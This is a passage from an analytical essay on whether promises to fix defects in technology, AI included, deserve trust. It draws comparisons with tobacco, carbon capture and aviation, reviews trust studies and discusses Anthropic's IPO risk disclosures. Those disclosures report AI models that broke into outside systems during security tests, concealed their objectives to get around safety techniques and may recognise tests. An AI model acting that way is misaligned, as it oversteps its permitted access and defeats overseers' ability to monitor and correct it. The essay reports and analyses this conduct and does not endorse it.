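In February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first formal trial of pig kidneys, which could eventually include 50 patients, according to HCPLive. That was 29 years after the date the British company had expected. The trial is deliberately slow. NYU Langone Health says that doctors must wait 12 weeks between the first and second patients, and that an independent committee will review the first six cases before anyone else can take part.

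AI developers can run a new model through thousands of test questions in a day, so they may find the next barrier in weeks, where transplant surgeons need years. But they can also release the model to millions of people at once, whereas a transplant team that misjudges a repair harms a few patients who agreed to the risk and whom doctors watch closely.

### Low-tar cigarettes

In 1953 the presidents of five American tobacco companies met to plan a response to public worry about smoking and health. They agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less dangerous than the others. In January 1954 the industry published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which treated the link with lung cancer as unproven and called for more research. The companies kept to this position for more than forty years while privately accepting that smoking caused disease, according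 to *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld most of a federal court's 2006 findings.

Cigarette makers called for more research, which presented the danger as an open question. They also added filters and then sold "light" and "low-tar" brands to smokers worried about their health, so cigarettes seemed to be getting safer. The tar figures came from a machine that took a puff of fixed size once a minute. Many filters had tiny holes that let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machine collected less tar.

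When addicted smokers get less nicotine from each puff, they puff more often, inhale more deeply, hold the smoke in longer or light another cigarette. Their fingers and lips also cover the holes in the filter. These habits bring in more tar along with the nicotine, so smokers of low-tar brands did not take in less tar.

The trial court found that the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier. For some time they understood smokers' habits better than regulators and public health researchers did. They still promoted these cigarettes as "health reassurance" brands. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence that the design changes had reduced disease among smokers.

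This harmed smokers' health, especially that of people who switched brands when they might have quit. Judge Gladys Kessler wrote in the 2006 decision that the deception had raised sales of light cigarettes and "assuaged the fears of smokers", in a passage quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *“Light” and “Low-Tar” Cigarettes*. She found that the companies had committed fraud by selling low-tar brands as a fix they knew did not work, but that the government had failed to prove they had deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market.

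In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) defended "light" and "low-tar" as accurate summaries of the results of the standard test. They were accurate, but the repair had improved the test results without improving the product in use. This can happen with any technology judged by a standard test. An AI company that trains a model to do well on a benchmark, for example, may raise the score by more than it helps users. A date and a measurable target are therefore not enough to make a promise of repair trustworthy. Someone also has to check that the measure still tracks the harm when ordinary people use the product.

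Kessler banned the misleading terms and ordered the companies to publish corrections. She refused to order a national stop-smoking programme, and the appeals court had already ruled that the law did not let the government take back the profits. After the decision, the companies' share prices reached new highs, according to FindLaw. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. That year a new federal law removed "light" and similar words from American packets, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. The corrections appeared in advertisements only in 2017 and 2018, after what the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* calls years of appeal and delay by the companies. Shops had to display them from October 2023.

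The case against the cigarette makers rested on their own documents, which showed that they knew their public statements were false. Critics sometimes compare AI companies to the tobacco industry, but no court has found that an AI company knew its promise to fix a defect was false. California's ruling against Tesla did not depend on secret knowledge. AI companies have also published results that count against them. OpenAI reported that its newer models hallucinated more, and Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of Claude's break-ins.

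That openness is evidence against a conspiracy of the tobacco kind, but outsiders cannot tell what an AI company has chosen not to publish. The public learned what the cigarette makers knew mainly because lawsuits forced them to hand over their files. The other difference is easier to establish, because tests by outside firms show that language models now give fewer false answers, whereas low-tar cigarettes did not reduce the harm to smokers.

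### Carbon capture

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate. Carbon capture and storage is meant to repair this defect by separating the carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and burying it underground. McLaren and Markusson, of Lancaster University, discuss it alongside other technologies in their 2020 history, *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. They argue that governments have changed the form of their climate targets every few years, and that new technological promises came with each change.

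| Climate meetings | How governments expressed the target | Technologies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the air | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture on fossil fuels, then on bioenergy |
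| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Keep to a total budget of emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air, mostly through bioenergy |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | More ways of removing carbon dioxide |

Bioenergy with carbon capture involves growing plants, which take carbon dioxide from the air, then burning them for power and burying the gas released. In theory, this reverses earlier emissions. McLaren and Markusson expect the next promise to be reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which would lower temperatures without removing any carbon dioxide.

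They trace the delay partly to the computer models used to advise governments. These models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, and they discount future costs, so a dollar spent later counts as less than a dollar spent now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $100 in thirty years counts as spending about $23 today. Later removal is then cheaper in the model than any present cut that costs more than $23 a tonne. When modellers add a technology that can remove carbon dioxide later, the cheapest plan therefore has slower cuts now.

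If governments then cut emissions slowly and the technology does not arrive, too little time remains to meet the target by ordinary means, and modellers can meet it only by assuming even more carbon removal. The plan then depends on a technology that was first included in the models to save money. Van Lente had seen promises about membranes turn into requirements in much the same way, but in this case the required technology hardly exists at the necessary scale.

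In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, set out a plan for 100 large carbon capture projects by 2020. At the end of 2020, 26 commercial projects were operating, according to the Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology. They could capture about 40 million tonnes a year, roughly 0.1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. By 2025 the institute counted 77 projects with a capacity of about 64 million tonnes. McLaren and Markusson point out that most captured gas has gone into oil fields to push out more oil.

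Meanwhile, companies built new fossil-fuel power stations that were "ready" for capture equipment, which committed them to even less than a promise to install it. Emitters benefit from the delay, and McLaren and Markusson say that the risk passes to vulnerable people in the future and in poorer countries. A promise of repair can do this harm even when nobody lies. McLaren and Markusson do not accuse anyone of fraud, and write that scientists and modellers may have made each promise in good faith and that the delay may have become visible only in hindsight.

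McLaren and Markusson's history cannot prove that the promises caused the delay. Most of its national examples come from the United Kingdom, and politicians who disliked expensive emissions cuts might have postponed them anyway. McLaren and Markusson also list the financial crisis and public opposition among the reasons carbon capture stalled. Their list of disappointing technologies leaves out solar power, the great success of the period. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2020, so a government that distrusted all technological promises would have been wrong about solar. It could have distinguished solar from carbon capture by their records, because solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades as factories made more of them, and carbon capture in power stations had no such history.

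The plan to automate alignment research resembles the assumption in climate models that carbon dioxide will be removed from the air later. In both cases, people continue an activity that enlarges a problem because they expect a later technology to deal with it. OpenAI's timetable has also slipped, but its chief scientist hopes that companies will slow down, whereas the recommendations based on the climate models were for slower cuts in emissions.

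The comparison is weaker for ordinary defects such as false answers, because carbon capture faces limits of physics and cost that software does not. Separating and compressing the gas takes energy, and in 2005 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that a power station with capture would need 10 to 40 per cent more energy than one without it. Each new plant also needs its own equipment, pipes and storage site, and hardly anyone will buy buried carbon dioxide unless a government pays for it or taxes emissions. An AI company can copy an improved model to all its customers at little cost, and many customers will pay for fewer errors. But that incentive works only for defects that customers notice and care about, and a model that flatters its users may sell better than one that doesn't.

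### Airliners

In commercial aviation, the defect was the risk of death, and it did shrink. The table shows that risk per passenger boarding worldwide, as calculated by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
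| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk in the last period was about a fortieth of that in the first, though bad years still occur. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

Time and better engineering explain part of the improvement, but two early crashes show why they were not enough. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers did not know why, so they modified every part they thought might have failed, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people.

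The authorities grounded the Comet. Investigators put a complete cabin into a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal burst. They traced the fault to fatigue, the growth of tiny cracks under repeated stress. The earlier modifications had been made before anyone knew the cause, and the passengers on the second aircraft had in effect tested them. Later designers at any company could use the findings.

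Aviation made this kind of investigation routine. Under international rules, the aim of an accident inquiry is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, which courts can do separately. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the aviation regulator since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer. The board publishes its findings but cannot order repairs. The regulator can require every owner of an aircraft type to make a repair, or ground the type entirely.

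Inquiries begin after people have died, so airlines also have to report serious incidents that did not end in a crash. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early over Virginia and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks after the United incident, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake near the same place and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. In 1976 NASA started to collect confidential, voluntary reports from pilots at all airlines. A pilot who reports an honest mistake gets some protection from punishment.

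Before an airline may carry passengers in a new design, the manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that it is safe and have it certified. For large airliners, a failure that would make a crash almost certain must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion hours of flight. No single fault may cause such a failure. The manufacturer cannot redefine this measurable target after a failure.

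Nobody knows exactly how much of the improvement came from these rules rather than from better engines, radar and flight simulators. Differences between countries suggest the rules mattered. Barnett and Reig Torra found the risk in the most dangerous group of countries more than thirty times as high as in the safest group between 2018 and 2022, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same models. Older aircraft and poorer airports may explain some of the gap.

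Aviation's safety system can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 one of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system responded to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing promised a software update. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the crash, it reminded pilots what to do if the automatic system misfired and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared the update. The FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, for twenty months in the United States.

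Boeing said how it would fix the defect and eventually did so, and the updated aircraft are in service today. But the promise did not protect the passengers in Ethiopia, who flew while the company was still working on the update. In late 2018, the most important of the four checks would have been to ask who bears the harm in the meantime, and a regulator had the power to act on the answer.

AI has only parts of such a system. The AI Incident Database receives no compulsory reports. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to an outside investigation of its models' break-ins, whereas an airline cannot refuse a crash investigation.

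Copying aviation's rules would be difficult, because AI changes much faster. The risk of flying roughly halved every decade, while OpenAI's published hallucination rate fell by about a third between August and December 2025. An airliner stays in service for decades, so a certificate that takes years to earn remains useful, but a language model may have a successor within months. A slow approval process could keep customers on a worse model, and a certificate for one version would be little evidence about the next.

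Aviation failures are also easier to investigate than AI failures. A crash is obvious, and the wreckage and flight recorders usually reveal its cause. A false answer from an AI model may go unnoticed, and even a developer who finds one often cannot explain which part of the model produced it. Aviation's reporting rules would be easier to apply to AI than its certification, because a company can describe a serious failure before anyone understands it. The TWA crew, for example, needed only to hear about United's mistake.

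## Whether a promise of improvement changes trust and perceived risk

Barkett could not tell from two essays whether readers believe the promises in them. Psychologists have come closer to an answer by giving people an adviser that makes mistakes, usually a forecasting program, and varying what participants learn about its ability to improve. These experiments mostly measure trust, by recording how far people follow the advice. There is much less evidence on perceived risk, meaning how likely and how serious people think a technology's harms are.

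### Losing confidence after an error

"Algorithm aversion" is a tendency to avoid an algorithm, here a formula or program that makes forecasts, even when it does better than a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer whose task was to predict from applicants' details how well each student would do. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts beside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

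The model did better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better, but even they were generally more reluctant to choose it than people who knew nothing about its performance. Seeing the larger human errors did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

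Errors may damage trust partly because people expect too much. In one of the airline studies, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six correctly. A company that promises near perfection could make later errors more damaging to trust, though Dietvorst and colleagues did not test the effect of promises.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare people with the model on several qualities. Participants rated people as better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice, with averages between 3.6 and 3.9 on a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference. The researchers suggested that convincing people that a model can learn might reduce their aversion to using one.

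Algorithm aversion is not universal. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People paid most for the algorithm's forecasts, although these were no better than the others. People may therefore trust a product too much at first and lose that trust when they see it fail, which is also when companies tend to promise improvement.

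### Claims and evidence that a system learns

Some experiments tell people only that a system learns, others show them figures indicating that it has improved, and others let them use a system that really has improved. Only the first kind tests something that resembles a company's promise of repair, so the results are not interchangeable.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found in seven preregistered studies that consumers often avoid algorithmic advice because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn reduced this reluctance.

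Walsh's *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives* describes one of the experiments, in which participants said whether a trained psychologist or an algorithm would be better at evaluating someone's personality. With no further information, 25 per cent chose the algorithm. Other participants saw figures in which both the psychologist and the algorithm improved from 60 to 80 per cent correct over a year, and 66 per cent of them chose the algorithm.

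That is a large difference, but the figures showed people both that the algorithm could learn and that it was right four times in five, exactly as often as the psychologist. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the improvement from the effect of the final score. A company that only says "our next model will be better" gives its customers no figures for either.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) came closer to isolating the effect of improvement. Participants played a call centre manager who had to estimate how many calls would arrive on a given day. An adviser, described as either an industry expert or prediction software, gave its own estimate. Both advisers gave identical advice, so any difference in participants' reactions came from the description.

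Some participants met the adviser only in the final round, which determined their bonus. The rest first saw eight of its estimates alongside the correct answers. Half of them saw an adviser whose error stayed at around 5.5 per cent, and the other half saw one whose error fell from 12 per cent in the first round to about 4.5 per cent in the eighth. The steady adviser's error in the eighth round was also about 4.5 per cent.

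The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 5,000 calls, heard the adviser say 6,000 and settled on 5,400 had moved 40 per cent of the way. The table gives the averages for the 452 people in the final sample.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight estimates, no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
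| Eight estimates, shrinking errors | 54.9% | 63.6% |

People relied much less on software they had seen make steady errors than on software they had not seen at work. When the software's errors shrank, most of the lost reliance came back, but the same improvement did not increase reliance on a human expert. The improving software was less accurate than the steady software over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3 per cent against 5.5. Preferring it was still sensible, because its recent errors were a better guide to its next one than its average was. The estimates are fairly uncertain, since the researchers excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished, and the gap in reliance between the steady software and the steady expert was only marginally significant.

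Berger and colleagues conclude that developers may want to emphasise their systems' ability to learn, so that users tolerate more errors. Their experiment supports a narrower recommendation, because nobody told the participants that the software would improve. They saw it improve, with the correct answer on the screen each time.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) comes closest to testing a claim of improvement on its own. It reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who had money at stake in tasks about finance or health care. When the researchers labelled an algorithm "learning", people used it more than they used algorithms without the label. Once the advice became accurate enough, further gains in accuracy increased the use of labelled algorithms more than the use of unlabelled ones.

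So labelling an algorithm as "learning" can change people's behaviour, and it seems to help them give a system credit for real progress. Unlike a promise of repair, the label describes an ability that the algorithm is supposed to have already, and it names no defect. It also came from researchers with nothing to sell. People might discount the same word from a company whose chatbot had just given them a false answer.

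Alvaro Chacon, who led the label study, has argued elsewhere that vocabulary affects acceptance. Using a year of Twitter posts, he subtracted the percentage of negative conversations from the percentage of positive ones for each term. The difference was 15 percentage points for "algorithm", 42 for "artificial intelligence" and 54 for "machine learning". But people tend to write "the algorithm" when they are complaining about what a social network shows them, and "machine learning" when they work in the field, so the words may reflect the writers' attitudes rather than cause them.

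Researchers in this field generally want people to use algorithms more, because algorithms often forecast better than people do. That is a good reason when the algorithm is better, but labeling a system as one that learns could also make people rely more on one that forecasts worse than they do, or that never improves.

### When people cannot see the errors

The participants in Berger's experiment could judge the software because they saw the correct answers. Chatbot users often do not see them, which affects how much an error reduces their trust and whether they can tell that a promised improvement has happened.

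*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured how much people would bid to use a generative AI tool after it had made one, three or five errors. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so four additional errors reduced bids modestly, by a little over a fifth.

People may not lose trust in an AI that gives wrong answers if nobody tells them the answers are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people repeatedly took advice, some of it false. Participants learned to rely less on unhelpful advisers only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Advisers arguing for false claims were as persuasive as those arguing for true ones when participants had little confidence in their own judgment, or when they saw fixed hints instead of having a conversation. The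 researchers note that much everyday use of AI may happen under similar conditions.

Many people who hear a promise to reduce hallucinations may not know how often the present model is wrong, so they can't tell whether the next one is wrong less often. Their trust may then depend mostly on what they hear about the product. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict high confidence among such users.

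### Apologies by AI systems

Other researchers study what happens when the machine itself apologises. *AI Apology*, a review of this work by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), identifies twelve components of an apology. It distinguishes two that companies tend to conflate in their statements. "Reform" is saying that one will do better, and "demonstration" is doing it. For example, a waiter looking at his phone spills coffee on a customer's book. He reforms when he says that he will keep the phone away, and demonstrates when he puts it away and replaces the book. A company that promises to repair a defect has offered reform but not yet demonstration.

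Experiments on such apologies have had mixed results. Several early studies found that an apology can restore trust in a robot, but in one of them it made the robot likeable again and did less to restore people's view of its intelligence. Most defects in AI products are failures of competence, so an apology may make a user feel better about a chatbot without giving them more reason to believe its next answer.

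*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots and sorted participants' comments by theme. After a hallucination, 20 per cent of comments made trust depend on the AI's future performance, and 18 per cent expressed a loss of trust. Another 14 per cent expressed a belief that AI can improve over time, compared with 10 per cent after ordinary factual errors.

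Some people, then, expect improvement without being promised it, as one would expect if they already hold the general belief in progress that van Lente thought specific promises rest on. The larger group that made trust conditional wanted to see improvement demonstrated. These comments show only what people say about their trust, and they might behave differently. A chatbot's apology also differs from a statement by its maker, because the maker can retrain or withdraw the model.

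### Concern about errors and other risks

Someone can follow a chatbot's advice on a spreadsheet and still think AI is dangerous, so we can learn little about perceived risk from experiments on advice. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, measured perceived risk a little more directly by asking people how worried they were about continued use of a system that had failed.

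In the first of their two studies, 594 people read about a college that tested its method of screening applicants, which was either a human officer or an algorithm. The method missed 16 of 30 students who had gone on to drop out. The researchers also varied which method they described as the established one, saying it was ten years old, used by 85 per cent of the industry and essential to the system. Participants rated the seriousness of the mistake and their concern on scales from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

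When human officers were the norm, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and identical human errors 4.23. When algorithms were the norm, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mainly because people judged the human more harshly, while concern about the algorithm hardly fell. Telling people that AI is now standard practice may therefore make the human alternative look worse without making the AI's mistakes seem much less serious.

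Outside the laboratory, most people hear about AI's defects from the news. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than hype. Just over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Grand claims were usually only a sentence or two from people in the industry who were developing the product.

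Articles that reported disappointment with AI often also described what it could already do and recommended more modest expectations. Some presented the slow progress as good news because it preserved jobs. A promise of improvement may therefore not reassure everyone. News that AI will soon make fewer mistakes may comfort a patient who worries about a wrong diagnosis but alarm a radiologist who worries about being replaced.

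The tone of the articles varied greatly with whom journalists quoted. Of the 52 articles that cited only people invested in the product, including university researchers who were building it, 71 per cent stressed benefits over costs, compared with 12 per cent of the 41 articles that cited no such person. Articles with only invested sources were also almost four times as likely as those with only uninvolved sources to include statements that the future would be better than the present. Journalists may choose sources to suit a story they have already planned, so the quotations may not have caused the optimism. Even so, a reader of an article with only invested sources is likely to see the defect presented alongside its expected fix, with nobody questioning the forecast.

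Vicsek and colleagues did not measure how readers reacted, and they caution that audiences seldom simply adopt a newspaper's view. The articles they studied also predate ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 brought a surge of coverage, so the tone of news about language models may be quite different.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) covers a longer period. It combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It studies "frames", the ready-made interpretations people use to make sense of something new, and identifies three main debates: whether AI's abilities come from deliberate design or emerge as developers add computing power, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up.

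These frames could affect how someone hears a promise of repair. Someone who believes that abilities emerge with scale may expect a defect to disappear in the next, larger model. If they think people design AI as they design other tools, they may be more likely to see the same defect as a fault that somebody should have corrected before selling the product. Anthis and colleagues also found that people struggle to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society, and a frame that makes improvement seem automatic might add to that difficulty. But interviews and word patterns can't establish that a frame changes how much risk a person perceives.

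### An experiment that would test a promise of repair

None of these studies tested the effect of an industry promise to fix a specific defect, and none measured whether hype or warnings from companies change public concern about AI. Researchers could test the effect of such a promise with methods they already use.

Suppose participants answer 40 factual questions with help from a chatbot that gets eight of them wrong. The experimenters reveal the correct answers, so every participant knows about the errors. Each participant then reads one of four messages from the chatbot's maker. The first describes the product without mentioning errors, the second admits the error rate, and the third admits it and says the next version will be better. The fourth promises no more than two errors in 40 by the following month and explains how the company will achieve this.

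Participants then say how likely and how serious they think harm from the chatbot is, whether they would support restrictions on it, and how much they would pay to use it again. Their answers would show how the promise affects them before anyone can know whether it will be kept. Comparing responses to the second and third messages would separate the effect of the promise from the effect of candour. Barkett's "qualified acknowledgment" combines the two.

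A month later, everyone would return for another 40 questions. Within each message group, half would get a chatbot that makes two errors and half would get one that still makes eight. The experimenters would record separately how often people accept true and false answers, because a promise that increases both has made people more trusting but no better at telling them apart. If people who read a promise keep using the unimproved chatbot longer than the others do, the promise has given the company more time to fix the errors. If they stop using it sooner, the broken promise has hurt the company more than making no promise would have.

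With 150 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment would need 1,200 participants, about as many as the five label studies had combined. A second version could test whether people notice a broken promise when they aren't shown the correct answers in the later session, as they generally aren't in everyday use. The questions would have to be harmless because the chatbot would be misleading people on purpose, but people may be less patient with a promise about medical advice than with one about trivia.

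## Investment: prospectuses, share prices and company projects

Investors hear many of the same promises as users, but they can also read a prospectus, where a false statement could have serious consequences for the company. A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, before it first sells shares to the American public in an initial public offering (IPO). The prospectus must describe the risks of buying the shares, which for an AI company include the defects of its own models.

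### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026). Nine days later, Nolan described Anthropic as a $1 trillion company in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

Anthropic's IPO filing lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The filing from SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, lists them on 38 of more than 250 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when that company went public. But length alone is weak evidence of danger. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling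 set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its list.

Anthropic, unusually, warns investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills quotes another warning that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

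Most promises to fix a defect assume that it will shrink as development continues. In these passages, however, Anthropic says that what makes the product better could also make misalignment harder to detect and control. None of the warnings that Nolan, Ortutay and Mills quote comes with a forecast that the next model will behave better.

Anthropic sounds more confident outside its prospectus. In August 2026 it published the *Risk Report*, a long safety assessment of its models. The table compares the prospectus with this report and other company material.

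| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Models doing safety research | Misaligned models could undermine the research or make future models less safe | Claude found ways to reduce deception and other misbehaviour in models |
| Detecting misalignment | The ability to measure it may decline | Expected harm from known misalignment is low, and unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
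| Break-ins during security tests | Four models got into outside systems, with no sign of goals beyond their tasks or attempts to evade oversight | The models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
| The company's role | Its success depends on developing the best models, and safety measures may not keep up | It is "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks" |

The two columns don't contradict each other. A risk can be low today and harder to measure next year, and the August report lists its own limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The harsher description of the break-ins came from Anthropic's own investigation in September. But the evidence that Claude can help repair misalignment appears in the research on automated alignment, and the possibility that Claude might spoil the repair appears in the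 risk list, so a reader who saw only one would miss the other.

Product announcements mainly report what a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2's score on freelance projects, for example, measures ability but gives investors no figure for the cost of failures. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. Whatever insurers don't pay would fall on shareholders or on the people harmed, which partly answers who bears the harm until the defects are fixed.

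In its filing, SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried a heightened risk of misinformation and of exploitative images made without people's consent. It said the modes were meant to give users more flexibility. Because the defect comes from a selling point, a better model would not necessarily remove it, and SpaceX would have to restrict the modes.

### The company as part of the remedy

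In the letter that opens their case to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had founded the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The company's legal form partly supports this claim. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

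This is close to Barkett's "implicit indispensability", except that the founders make the claim openly. It also encourages investors to treat a warning about AI as a reason to buy shares. If dangerous systems are coming anyway, funding the most careful company could make everyone safer. This argument assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its presence does not make them hurry, neither of which investors can easily check.

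In the post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2026) does not reject the argument outright. He is unsure what the right course would be, but he thinks that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker, is more hostile, accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its safety pledges. Huxiu recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe, and later removed the firm commitment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, defended the change by arguing that stopping training would do no good.

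Readers also disagree about whether the prospectus exaggerates the danger or plays it down. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as prosaic and tries to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that little of the filing concerns risks to anyone else, and wants companies to write a second prospectus for the public.

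Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills compares the document with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own staff have said. Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, Anthropic's plan for staying in business relies on models doing more of the research, which the prospectus also lists as a risk.

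### Why the wording differs

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out before the filing that Anthropic would have to describe the danger to the SEC. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue over an important false statement or omission in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, although they have a defence if they investigated properly. Overpraising a new model in a blog post does not by itself create this kind of liability.

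The law also limits what companies can say in ordinary announcements. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, it added little more than the type of share and a reminder that the announcement was not an offer to sell. It cited the rule that permits such brief notices.

These duties make a prospectus more informative than an advertisement, but it still isn't a plain statement of what the company believes. Lawyers tend to include anything that could go wrong, because adding a risk takes only a few lines and may defeat a lawsuit. SEC staff have also long asked companies to remove reassuring language from risk factors. These conventions partly explain why Anthropic's list doesn't promise to fix the problems it describes. General admissions such as "AI could be misused" commit the company to very little. Specific ones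 are better evidence because they can be compared with what happened, as with the statement that four of its models entered other organisations' systems.

### What the law allows companies to forecast

In 1995 Congress created a "safe harbour" so that companies could share their expectations without fear of a lawsuit every time one proved wrong. It protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it fail. The protection also applies if the investors who sue cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

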